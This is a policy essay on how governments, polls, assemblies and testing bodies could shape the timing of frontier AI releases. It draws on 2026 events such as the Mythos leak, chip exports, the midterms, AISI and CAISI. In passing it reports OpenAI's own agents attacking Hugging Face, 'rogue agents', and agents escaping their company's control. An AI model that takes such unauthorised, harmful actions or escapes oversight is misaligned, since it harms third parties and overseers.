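*An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) examined 760 articles about AI from six British news outlets. Nearly 60% were about industry products, announcements or initiatives. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. The sample predates ChatGPT, so the balance may have changed, especially after the break-ins and staff protests of 2026. But journalists still depend on developers for most information about unreleased models.

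Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) studied which AI dangers news outlets in 27 countries cover. Harms to society got the most coverage, followed by legal and rights problems, harmful content, effects on people's thinking, existential risks and environmental risks. This order matters for timing because a reader worried about biased hiring software will probably want rules about its use, while one worried about extinction may want to stop the next training run.

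Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested some critics' complaint that stories about extinction distract people from harm that is already happening. In experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reading about existential risks made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. They remained more worried about the immediate harms than about catastrophe.

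### Two stories that came out early

On 26 March 2026, Fortune reported that Anthropic was testing Mythos, after the company accidentally left a draft announcement where outsiders could find it. Anthropic confirmed that the model existed and officially launched it on 7 April, so the report gave the public 12 days' notice. But the report can't be the reason Anthropic kept the release so small, because the draft already included early access for defenders.

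The other story concerned chip exports to China. On 7 November, the New York Times reported that the Commerce Department had approved about two dozen Chinese companies to buy or assemble Nvidia's H200 chips. Twelve days later, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released licensing records covering nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

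Between the two dates, the department tightened its rules on renting chips through overseas data centres. Officials could hardly have drafted the change from scratch in nine days, so at most the article may have sped it up. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia said it had since stopped H200 shipments to China, so there is no sign that the reporting deprived anyone of chips.

It may have had more influence on Congress, where both parties' leaders in the House supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. But Lau and colleagues also attribute the pressure to a separate scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive. In both cases, reporters changed when the public found out, but the order of events doesn't show that reporters changed when anyone got a model or a chip.

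### What Americans think about the speed of AI

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. Pew Research Center asked, "Do you think artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing..." and offered the answers "too quickly", "too slowly", "at about the right pace" and "not sure" (*American Trends Panel Wave 187*, 2026). AP-NORC asked about AI's development in the United States (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026) and offered the answers "too fast", "about right" and "too slow" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

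| Poll in 2026 | People asked | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 17–23 February | 5,119 adults | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| YouGov, 9–11 May | US adults | 71% | 27% | 2% | apparently not offered |
| YouGov, 29 May–1 June | US adults | 65% | 22% | 1% | about 12% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | 64% | 27% | 8% | not reported |

The two YouGov results show how much the answer options can matter. In early May, when every respondent seems to have had to take a side, 71% chose "too fast" (YouGov, 2026). Three weeks later, about 12% gave no opinion on a similar YouGov question, and "too fast" fell to 65%. Public opinion probably hadn't changed much in between.

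The summer's break-ins also affected these figures less than one might expect, since Pew's result from February is almost the same as AP-NORC's from September. Differences between the questions could hide a small change, though. The desire for slower AI isn't new. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reported a 2023 survey of 1,001 voters, commissioned by the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, in which 72% wanted to slow development and 8% wanted to speed it up. Developers kept releasing stronger models for the next three years, so a large majority in a poll isn't enough to delay releases.

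One reason is that few people base their vote on this issue, so politicians can safely ignore an opinion about it even when most people hold it. In May 2026, only 1% of 1,500 likely voters in competitive districts chose AI as the top priority for Congress, according to Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026).

People also want conflicting things. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a September survey of 2,051 adults, found that Americans preferred slowing AI down to stopping it, but most also thought the United States must develop it faster than China. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that when 1,001 registered voters had to choose in December 2025, eight in ten chose careful development over rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. The word "careful" may have raised that share by making the alternative sound careless.

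Voters don't agree on who should slow AI down. The same Fox News poll found them split between the industry (28%), state governments (26%) and Congress (24%). In Pew's survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. A government could cite these polls as some support for a slowdown, but they would give it little help in designing one.

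### What the midterms can show

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, and Lau and colleagues wrote that voters appeared to have given lawmakers a mandate to address AI. The evidence is an NBC exit poll in which 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*).

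CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also gives a figure of over half, but this isn't independent confirmation because the networks share one survey with the Associated Press. The survey combined about 75,000 interviews before election day with about 25,000 at polling places, according to the Associated Press' *What to know about The AP Voter Poll*.

A survey of this size is good at showing who voted, which party they chose and what they said mattered to them. Pollsters also adjust it to match the final count, as Agiesta (2025) explains in *What to know about exit polls and how they’ve changed*. The results are still estimates, and Edwards-Levy (2025) warns in *CNN exit polls find voters in key races dissatisfied with Trump* that the earliest figures are the least reliable.

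The bigger difficulty is interpreting the answers, because voters could call any number of issues a major factor. About nine in ten called government corruption one, according to CBS News (2026), but when they had to choose a single issue, the economy came first and the state of democracy second.

The 56% figure is also about data centres rather than the speed of AI. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* describes an August survey of 1,000 adults in which 28% mentioned environmental damage when explaining their views on data centres, and only 13% expressed distrust of AI or its industry. A voter who objects to a data centre's noise and water use doesn't necessarily want a 90-day waiting period.

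An exit poll also can't show how people would have voted if nobody had mentioned data centres. The August survey found that opponents of data centres were more likely to support Democrats, even after the researchers allowed for party, ideology and demographics. This suggests the issue may have affected votes, but dislike of President Trump, who promotes data centres, could explain both the opposition and the support for Democrats. CBS News attributes the election result mainly to the economy and Trump. Even the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who wants AI slowed, ranks it as perhaps the fourth or fifth most important cause of the backlash.

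Local ballot measures had more direct effects. Voters approved 40 of 41 measures to restrict data centres and related construction, including a 180-day moratorium in Maine. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) notes that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that some only changed zoning or approval rules. Companies can build elsewhere, so the measures may move computing power more than they delay it.

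Politicians reacted before anyone voted. Texas's governor, Greg Abbott, called his state the future "epicenter of AI development" in 2025, but announced in 2026 that it would stop issuing permits for new data centres. He still lost the vote. The environment became a common objection even though it was the least covered kind of AI risk in the 2025 study of news outlets. People may care more about a building near their home than about what leads the national news.

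### The Danish consensus conference

Polls mostly collect quick answers from people who have had little reason to study the subject. From 1987, the Danish Board of Technology, which advised parliament, used consensus conferences to find out what ordinary people think after they have studied it. A conference worked roughly like this:

1. The board chose about 14 volunteers who differed in age, sex, education, job and region, and who had no special knowledge of the subject.
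2. Over two weekends, the panel learned the basics, wrote its own questions and helped to choose the experts.
3. At a public meeting lasting several days, the experts answered those questions and the panel cross-examined them. Politicians and journalists could attend.
4. The panel wrote a report and read it out. The experts could correct factual mistakes but not the conclusions, and the board sent the report to members of parliament.

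A consensus panel is supposed to judge values, which Kantrowitz's science court would have kept out. It can say that a benefit isn't worth a risk, and a physicist has no special authority on that question. But fourteen volunteers are too few to represent a country statistically, and another fourteen might reach a different conclusion.

Parliament didn't have to follow the reports, but sometimes it did. After the first conference, on gene technology in industry and agriculture, Parliament left genetic work on animals out of a national research programme. After another in 1989, it decided to allow food irradiation only for dried spices. Members might have made some of these decisions without a panel, and other reports had less clear results.

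In 1994, the Science Museum in London organised a panel of 16 people on plant biotechnology. After a few days of preparation, the panel gave GM crops qualified support and asked for clear labels. No minister had to respond, and unlabelled GM soya arrived in Britain two years later. Labels might not have prevented the public from rejecting GM food, but the panel had identified a problem that the industry overlooked.

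### A citizens' panel on AI

Citizens' assemblies use a similar method with more people, usually chosen by lottery. In 2024, while Belgium held the presidency of the EU's Council of Ministers, its government brought together 60 randomly selected residents to discuss how the EU should handle AI. They heard from experts over three weekends between February and April, then gave the government their views.

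The panel's work was meant to inform the EU's priorities for the following years, but no law or delayed release is known to have come from it. It came too late to influence the most important decision, the EU AI Act. Negotiators had settled the Act's main terms in December 2023, and the European Parliament approved it in March 2024, while the panel was still meeting.

An assembly could not review AI models one at a time, because the eleven weeks between the two Astra models would hardly be enough to select a panel and hold its meetings. It would be more useful to ask people in advance which harms would justify holding a model back, and how much benefit they would give up to avoid them. An authority would then have their answers ready when the next model arrived, though the law would have to require it to use them.

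## Why might governments be poorly prepared, and what would prepare them?

A citizens' assembly can tell an authority which harms people won't accept, but officials still have to recognise a dangerous model, understand it and act in time. Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that governments are badly placed to do this. He wrote that Congress can take several years to act, and that in that time AI could go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

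Amodei sells the technology he describes, so he gains if people believe it is powerful. But Brookings, a think tank with no models to sell, made a similar argument three years earlier. Its 2023 paper *The three challenges of AI regulation* warned that AI could outpace both the expertise and the legal authority of the American government. This argument combines several weaknesses that need different remedies.

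### Developers know more than officials

AI developers don't share much of what they know about their products, partly for commercial reasons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Public data doesn't supply the missing information. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) notes that AI-assisted scams, blackmail and fake sexual images are already causing harm, but that systematic data on how common or severe they are remains limited. News reports can serve as an early warning, though an increase in stories about one danger may reflect reporters' interest rather than a rise in cases.

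Access to company records would solve only part of this problem, because developers don't know everything either. OpenAI learned of its own agents' attack on Hugging Face a week late.

Good tests are also expensive. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, warned that estimates of a model's hacking ability depend on how much computing power testers use (MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026)). Low-budget tests tend to underestimate abilities, so a government with a small testing budget is likely to think models are safer than they are.

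### Experts can earn more elsewhere

Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Congress in July that it was hard to recruit people to test AI models because they could easily earn more in the private sector (FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). Most American civil servants' salaries are capped at about $200,000. In 2025, Anthropic advertised many research jobs at over $300,000, not counting shares.

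Kratsios wants experts to work in government for short "tours of duty". This would bring in people who know the latest methods, but an official who expects to return to industry may be reluctant to offend a future employer.

Politics, as well as pay, can make it hard for governments to recruit AI researchers. In April, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns became head of CAISI, the American government's testing centre. The White House removed him after four days, partly because it was hostile to Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. His removal may discourage other researchers from leaving well-paid jobs to work for the government.

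### Law takes years

The EU AI Act is the clearest example of slow legislation. The table sets its main dates beside OpenAI's leading model at the time.

| Date | Step | OpenAI's leading model |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the law | GPT-3 |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree the main terms | GPT-4 |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force, with most duties still to come | GPT-4o |
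| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin | o3, then GPT-5 five days later |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | GPT-5.6 |
| December 2027 | Postponed duties begin for high-risk uses, such as hiring | Unknown |
| August 2028 | Postponed duties begin for AI in products that other safety laws cover | Unknown |

The duties for hiring and similar uses were originally due in August 2026. The EU postponed them largely because the detailed technical standards weren't ready, so faster voting in parliament would not have been enough. If a company released new models at the interval between the two Astra models, it could replace its leading model six times during the postponement alone.

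The EU's slow process also had an advantage. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models, and negotiators added them later. A law passed within a year would have missed the systems that now cause most concern.

Amodei sees the same danger in his own company's voluntary rules. He writes that with a fixed list of requirements, those that turn out to matter little may take up 95% of the effort (a number probably not meant literally), while some of the biggest risks aren't on the list at all. However, companies can rewrite a voluntary policy more quickly than a parliament can amend a law.

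Slow regulation can hold back good products too. A typical candidate drug already takes seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process, and Amodei expects AI to produce far more candidates than today's regulators can handle. He wants agencies to decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept a computer simulation in place of an animal test.

### Which mistakes officials get blamed for

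Regulators have the same reason as politicians to prefer delay. In 1974, Alexander Schmidt, then head of the FDA, said that he couldn't find a single case in which a congressional committee had investigated the agency for failing to approve a drug, and that hearings criticising its approvals were too frequent to count.

Patients can change this by drawing attention to the delay. In October 1988, AIDS activists protested at the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs. The agency created its accelerated approval route in 1992.

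With AI, the bias may run in the opposite direction, with officials too lenient until there is an obvious disaster and too strict afterwards. When Fable 5 went offline, its customers knew immediately what they had lost, and its maker had lawyers in Washington. A hospital that suffers a break-in may never find out whether an AI model helped the hackers, let alone which official could have delayed that model. This bias is only an inference from officials' incentives, because governments have made too few decisions about AI releases to test it.

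### The state needs the companies

British and American officials examine unreleased models under agreements that the developers could end. Governments also rely on the companies for tools. Britain plans to spend £100 million on an AI Biosecurity Lab, and firms including OpenAI and Anthropic have promised another £200 million in credits for using their models (TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million*). The credits will give the lab's scientists access to some of the best models available, but they will also lead the scientists to build their methods around products that another part of the same government is testing for danger.

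Governments also use AI to defend their own computer systems. Two British pilot projects have helped find and fix more than a thousand potential weaknesses in government systems, and ministers are extending the programme, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). A minister who orders a dangerous model offline might therefore disable some of the government's own defences.

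### Improvising without rules

A government can have good experts and still ignore them. CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June shutdown, and its head was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. But Transformer reports that the tests had little influence and the outcome depended on a struggle between people close to the president. They included the White House chief of staff, the Treasury secretary, a former AI adviser and several business leaders.

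No law required the officials to listen to CAISI. They could decide without reading the test results, so better tests would have made little difference. A rule written beforehand could have specified whose evidence counted.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

In the 1960s, Congress worried that it lacked expertise of its own. Much of its scientific advice came from agencies that wanted it to fund their projects. Representative Chuck Mosher complained that members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies". In 1972, Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to give it early warning of what new technologies might do.

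The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* describes the office's safeguards against party bias. Six senators and six representatives sat on its board, half from each party, and the chair alternated between the two chambers. A committee chair could request a study, including on behalf of the minority party. The office's staff and outside experts set out the options and their likely consequences without recommending one.

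OTA produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents on subjects including acid rain, health care and lie detectors. Its budget grew from $2 million in 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995. Congress capped its permanent staff at 143 for its last decade.

The most common complaint was that OTA was too slow. A full study could take 18 months or more, and Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said the reports often arrived well after Congress had decided. But OTA also gave briefings and wrote shorter memos, so Congress could use its work before the final report came out.

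The balanced board didn't stop accusations of bias either. In the 1980s, an OTA study cast doubt on President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused some OTA staff of wanting to discredit the plan. Three outside reviewers told OTA's director not to withdraw the study, but Heritage replied that the reviewers were also unsympathetic to missile defence. Rush Holt, a physicist and former congressman, later defended the study, saying the technology clearly wouldn't work as claimed. A technical answer can have such large political consequences that the losing side will doubt it no matter who sits on the board.

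Republicans won both houses in 1994 and promised to shrink the government. Ron Packard, who led the effort to cut OTA's funding, said it had "done a good job" but duplicated the work of other bodies. A compromise to cut its budget by about a third and move it into the Congressional Research Service failed. OTA closed on 29 September 1995 (Office of Technology Assessment, *The OTA Legacy*).

Congress later asked its auditors, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to take on some of this work. They began with a pilot study of biometric border controls in 2002 and had produced 16 technology assessments by 2019, fewer than one a year. OTA produced 750 documents, but many of them were shorter, so the two counts aren't directly comparable. In 2019, GAO set up a larger science and technology unit with 49 analysts and planned to expand it to 140.

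### How European offices differ

Several European parliaments set up their own versions of OTA and have kept them. Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology is best known for briefings of about four pages, which members can read before a debate. The German parliament contracts the work out to a research institute, and the Dutch Rathenau Institute tries to inform public debate as well as legislators.

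In France, members of parliament lead the studies themselves. After local protests stopped work on possible burial sites for highly radioactive waste, Christian Bataille, a member of the assessment office, reported in 1990 on what to do with the waste. A law passed the next year required up to 15 years of research into three methods before parliament decided what to do. In 2006, parliament chose deep underground storage as the main approach.

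This is a good example of an assessment office influencing timing. The law set a deadline and specified what people had to learn by then, so the delay had a purpose. But a 15-year schedule would be useless for AI, which changes far more in that time than nuclear waste does.

### What Britain and the United States have built

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows that a government can build expertise in AI quickly. Britain started with a small task force in 2023, and by its own account AISI now has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing. It has hired researchers despite paying them much less than the leading companies do, so good access and interesting work can partly make up for a lower salary.

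The American centre has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and much less money. The comparison draws on Transformer and on an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

| | Britain's AISI | America's CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | £66 million | $10 million, plus a $10 million loan spread over two years |
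| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Less than a third of AISI's total staff |
| Leadership | An interim director from the intelligence service GCHQ | No permanent director |
| Access before release | Yes, by agreement | Yes, by agreement |
| Published test results | Yes | Stopped in June 2026 |
| Power to stop a release | None | None |

The difference seems to affect results. Transformer reports that the safety documents for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that CAISI found. This is an imperfect measure, since CAISI, the American centre, may have told the companies about weaknesses they didn't publish. CAISI also has some very good people, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on aligning language models.

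The gap may widen. In October, Britain announced another £120 million for AISI (The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). Britain's budget also included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

A US House committee unanimously approved a bill that would make CAISSI permanent and give it $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs about $100 million. Wiblin suggests adding the money to a bill that the president can't easily veto, such as the annual defence bill. Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, but overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate.

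More money wouldn't protect CAISI's independence. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. This could give the centre more influence, as supporters hope, or let political staff soften its findings. Outsiders can't tell which is happening while the findings stay secret.

The claim that governments can't understand frontier AI is too strong. Britain built a capable testing body in about three years, but it tests mostly American models and can't block any of them. The American government has shown it can take a model offline, but it gives its own testers little say in that decision.

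### Three weeks to authorise a vaccine

The COVID-19 vaccines are the best evidence that a regulator can also act quickly. Pfizer and BioNTech began their main trial, of about 44,000 people, on 27 July 2020. They applied to the FDA for emergency authorisation on 20 November and received it three weeks later, on 11 December. The agency's target for reviewing a priority drug is about six months. Britain's regulator had authorised the same vaccine on 2 December.

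The FDA authorized Covid-19 vaccines quickly while still requiring evidence that they worked. Companies overlapped phases of testing that they would normally run one after another, and governments ordered doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. The FDA published its standards before the results came in. It expected a vaccine to be at least 50% effective and asked companies to follow at least half of the participants for two months after their last dose. Pfizer's vaccine was about 95% effective.

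The legal power was ready too. Congress had written the modern rules for emergency authorisation in 2004, after letters containing anthrax killed five Americans.

But the FDA used the same power badly in March 2020. It authorised hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that President Trump had promoted, for COVID-19 patients despite very weak evidence, and withdrew the authorisation in June. The power to act quickly was useful when a good trial supported the decision. Frontier models still have no equivalent of the vaccine trial, so an AI agency with the same power might make more decisions like the one on hydroxychloroquine.

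### Could any authority know enough?

A sceptic could accept all this and still say that no number of staff would be enough. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among millions of people. Much of it concerns particular times and places and never appears in statistics. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and people across the world use less of it without knowing why. No central planner could collect what each of them knows about where they can use less.

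An official who delays a model can list some of its dangers but can't know what a nurse or a farmer would have done with it. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, drew a general rule from this problem in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He thinks people should be free to try new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that serious harm will follow, and that society can usually fix problems as they appear. His main example is the internet, which the American government largely left alone in the 1990s, and where projects like Wikipedia could start without an agency's approval.

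Like Peltzman's drug figures, this argument is a good reason not to let officials judge how useful a model is. It is a weaker reason to stop them from judging the risk of severe harm to outsiders, because a model's price doesn't reflect that harm. Knowledge about dangerous abilities is also less scattered than knowledge about tin, since much of it is in the test results of a few companies, which an inspector could read.

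The other reply is that people can't learn from a disaster that nobody survives. Bostrom argued in 2002 that trial and error doesn't work for threats to humanity's survival. Suppose each new frontier model had a 1% chance (an invented figure) of causing an irreparable disaster. The chance that at least one of 20 models would cause it is about 18%, and 20 models would take only about four years if they were released as far apart as the two Astra models. Fixing each model's smaller faults afterwards would reduce that chance only if it also made the next model less likely to cause the disaster.

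Thierer accepts precaution for harms that are immediate, irreversible and catastrophic, so the disagreement is mostly about how much evidence to require. He wants strong evidence before governments act, while people who fear a catastrophe reply that conclusive evidence might come only from the catastrophe itself. But someone can imagine a terrible outcome for almost any technology, and a government that stopped everything on those grounds would stop vaccines too. A government can reasonably ask for evidence of a specific route to disaster, such as a model that has already broken into well-protected systems, without waiting for the disaster.

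Hayek accepted some regulation, but he wanted governments to follow rules they had announced beforehand, so that people could plan around them. By that standard, even a crude published threshold is better than the secret American framework.

### Reviving the assessment office

Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), so it could bring OTA back by funding it and appointing a board. The House voted $6 million for this in 2019, but the final budget left it out. *Science, Technology, and Democracy*, from Harvard's Ash Center, proposes a successor called the Technology Assessment Service.

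The old law let a majority of OTA's board order witnesses to appear and hand over documents. This power would be especially useful for AI because a congressional office that had it could get evidence directly from the companies, instead of relying on what the White House lets CAISI publish.

But an 18-month study that began when Astra came out would appear in March 2028. A revived office should therefore leave individual models to others and work on questions that change more slowly, such as how long schools need to adapt or what evidence should be enough to stop a release. It would also have to show that it wasn't repeating GAO's work, since the complaint that OTA did so helped to close it.

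### Rules that can change or expire

An agency can keep a rule current if the law lets it update the details. The European Commission can change the EU's compute threshold unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments block the change. In California, a state department recommends updates each year, but the legislature has to pass them. The European method is faster and gives officials more discretion.

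An agency with the power to raise a threshold as computers improve could also raise it because companies asked. To guard against this, a law could let the agency tighten the threshold quickly but loosen it only after publishing its reasons and waiting for objections. In the United States, Congress would have to explicitly grant the power to change the threshold, because the Supreme Court told judges in *Loper Bright* (2024) to stop deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear law.

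Expiry dates make legislators revisit a rule, but not always carefully. The Patriot Act, which Congress passed within weeks of the September 2001 attacks, gave 16 surveillance powers an end date. In 2006, Congress made 14 of them permanent.

Drug review fees are a better precedent. The FDA's authority to collect them ends every five years, and the agency would lose a large part of its budget if Congress did nothing. Each renewal has therefore included new negotiations over how fast the FDA should review drugs. An AI law could tie an agency's funding to renewal in the same way, but every two years, because five years would leave time for about 24 models at the Astra interval. But a divided Congress might let a good law lapse, or companies might wait for it to end.

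### Licensed private evaluators

Amodei would let private organisations test models, with the government licensing and inspecting the organisations. They could pay market salaries, which governments struggle to do, and could lose their licences for poor work. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would have CAISSI run such a system. As drafted, the Act would require frontier companies to have a licensed auditor but would not require them to follow the auditor's recommendations.

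His main model for AI regulation, the Federal Aviation Administration, shows how delegation can fail. The agency lets employees of aircraft manufacturers do much of the safety checking on its behalf. It approved the Boeing 737 MAX without fully understanding software that could push the plane's nose down, partly because Boeing had withheld information. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A government that delegates its tests may need fewer experts, but those it keeps must be able to notice what the evaluators miss.

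How evaluators are chosen and paid also matters. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where each plant normally picked and paid its own pollution auditor. For some plants, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then polluted less.

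A chimney is much easier to recheck than an AI model, so the effect might be smaller for AI. But random assignment and central payment would be cheap to copy, and the White House accord currently leaves assignment and payment to the companies.

### Emergency powers written in advance

Wiblin thinks a severe AI incident would change politics within days. Many more legislators would join the debate, most of them knowing little about AI, and an angry public might welcome almost any action against the companies. He wants people to draft good laws now, while they have time to think. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) draws nearly the opposite lesson from current politics, because he thinks the threat of a veto gives Congress a chance to pass light rules that deal with the main concerns without sacrificing innovation.

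A narrow emergency law could satisfy some of both. Its powers would apply only in an AI emergency, and it would set out who can declare one, on what evidence, and which orders they can then give. These orders might include taking a hosted model offline, cutting a test system off from outside networks, or stopping a training run. The law should also set out how a company can appeal.

The main risk of emergency powers is that the emergency never ends. The United States has been in a declared state of emergency over Iran since 1979, because each president has renewed it every year. Under Britain's stricter Civil Contingencies Act of 2004, emergency regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days even with approval, though ministers can make new ones. The export controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so under a similar rule they would have needed Congress's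 approval to continue past the seventh.

The agency should practise using these powers with the companies. Even a well-written emergency law would have been useless in the week before OpenAI discovered what its agents had done in July. A drill would show how long a company takes to notice an escaped agent and cut it off.
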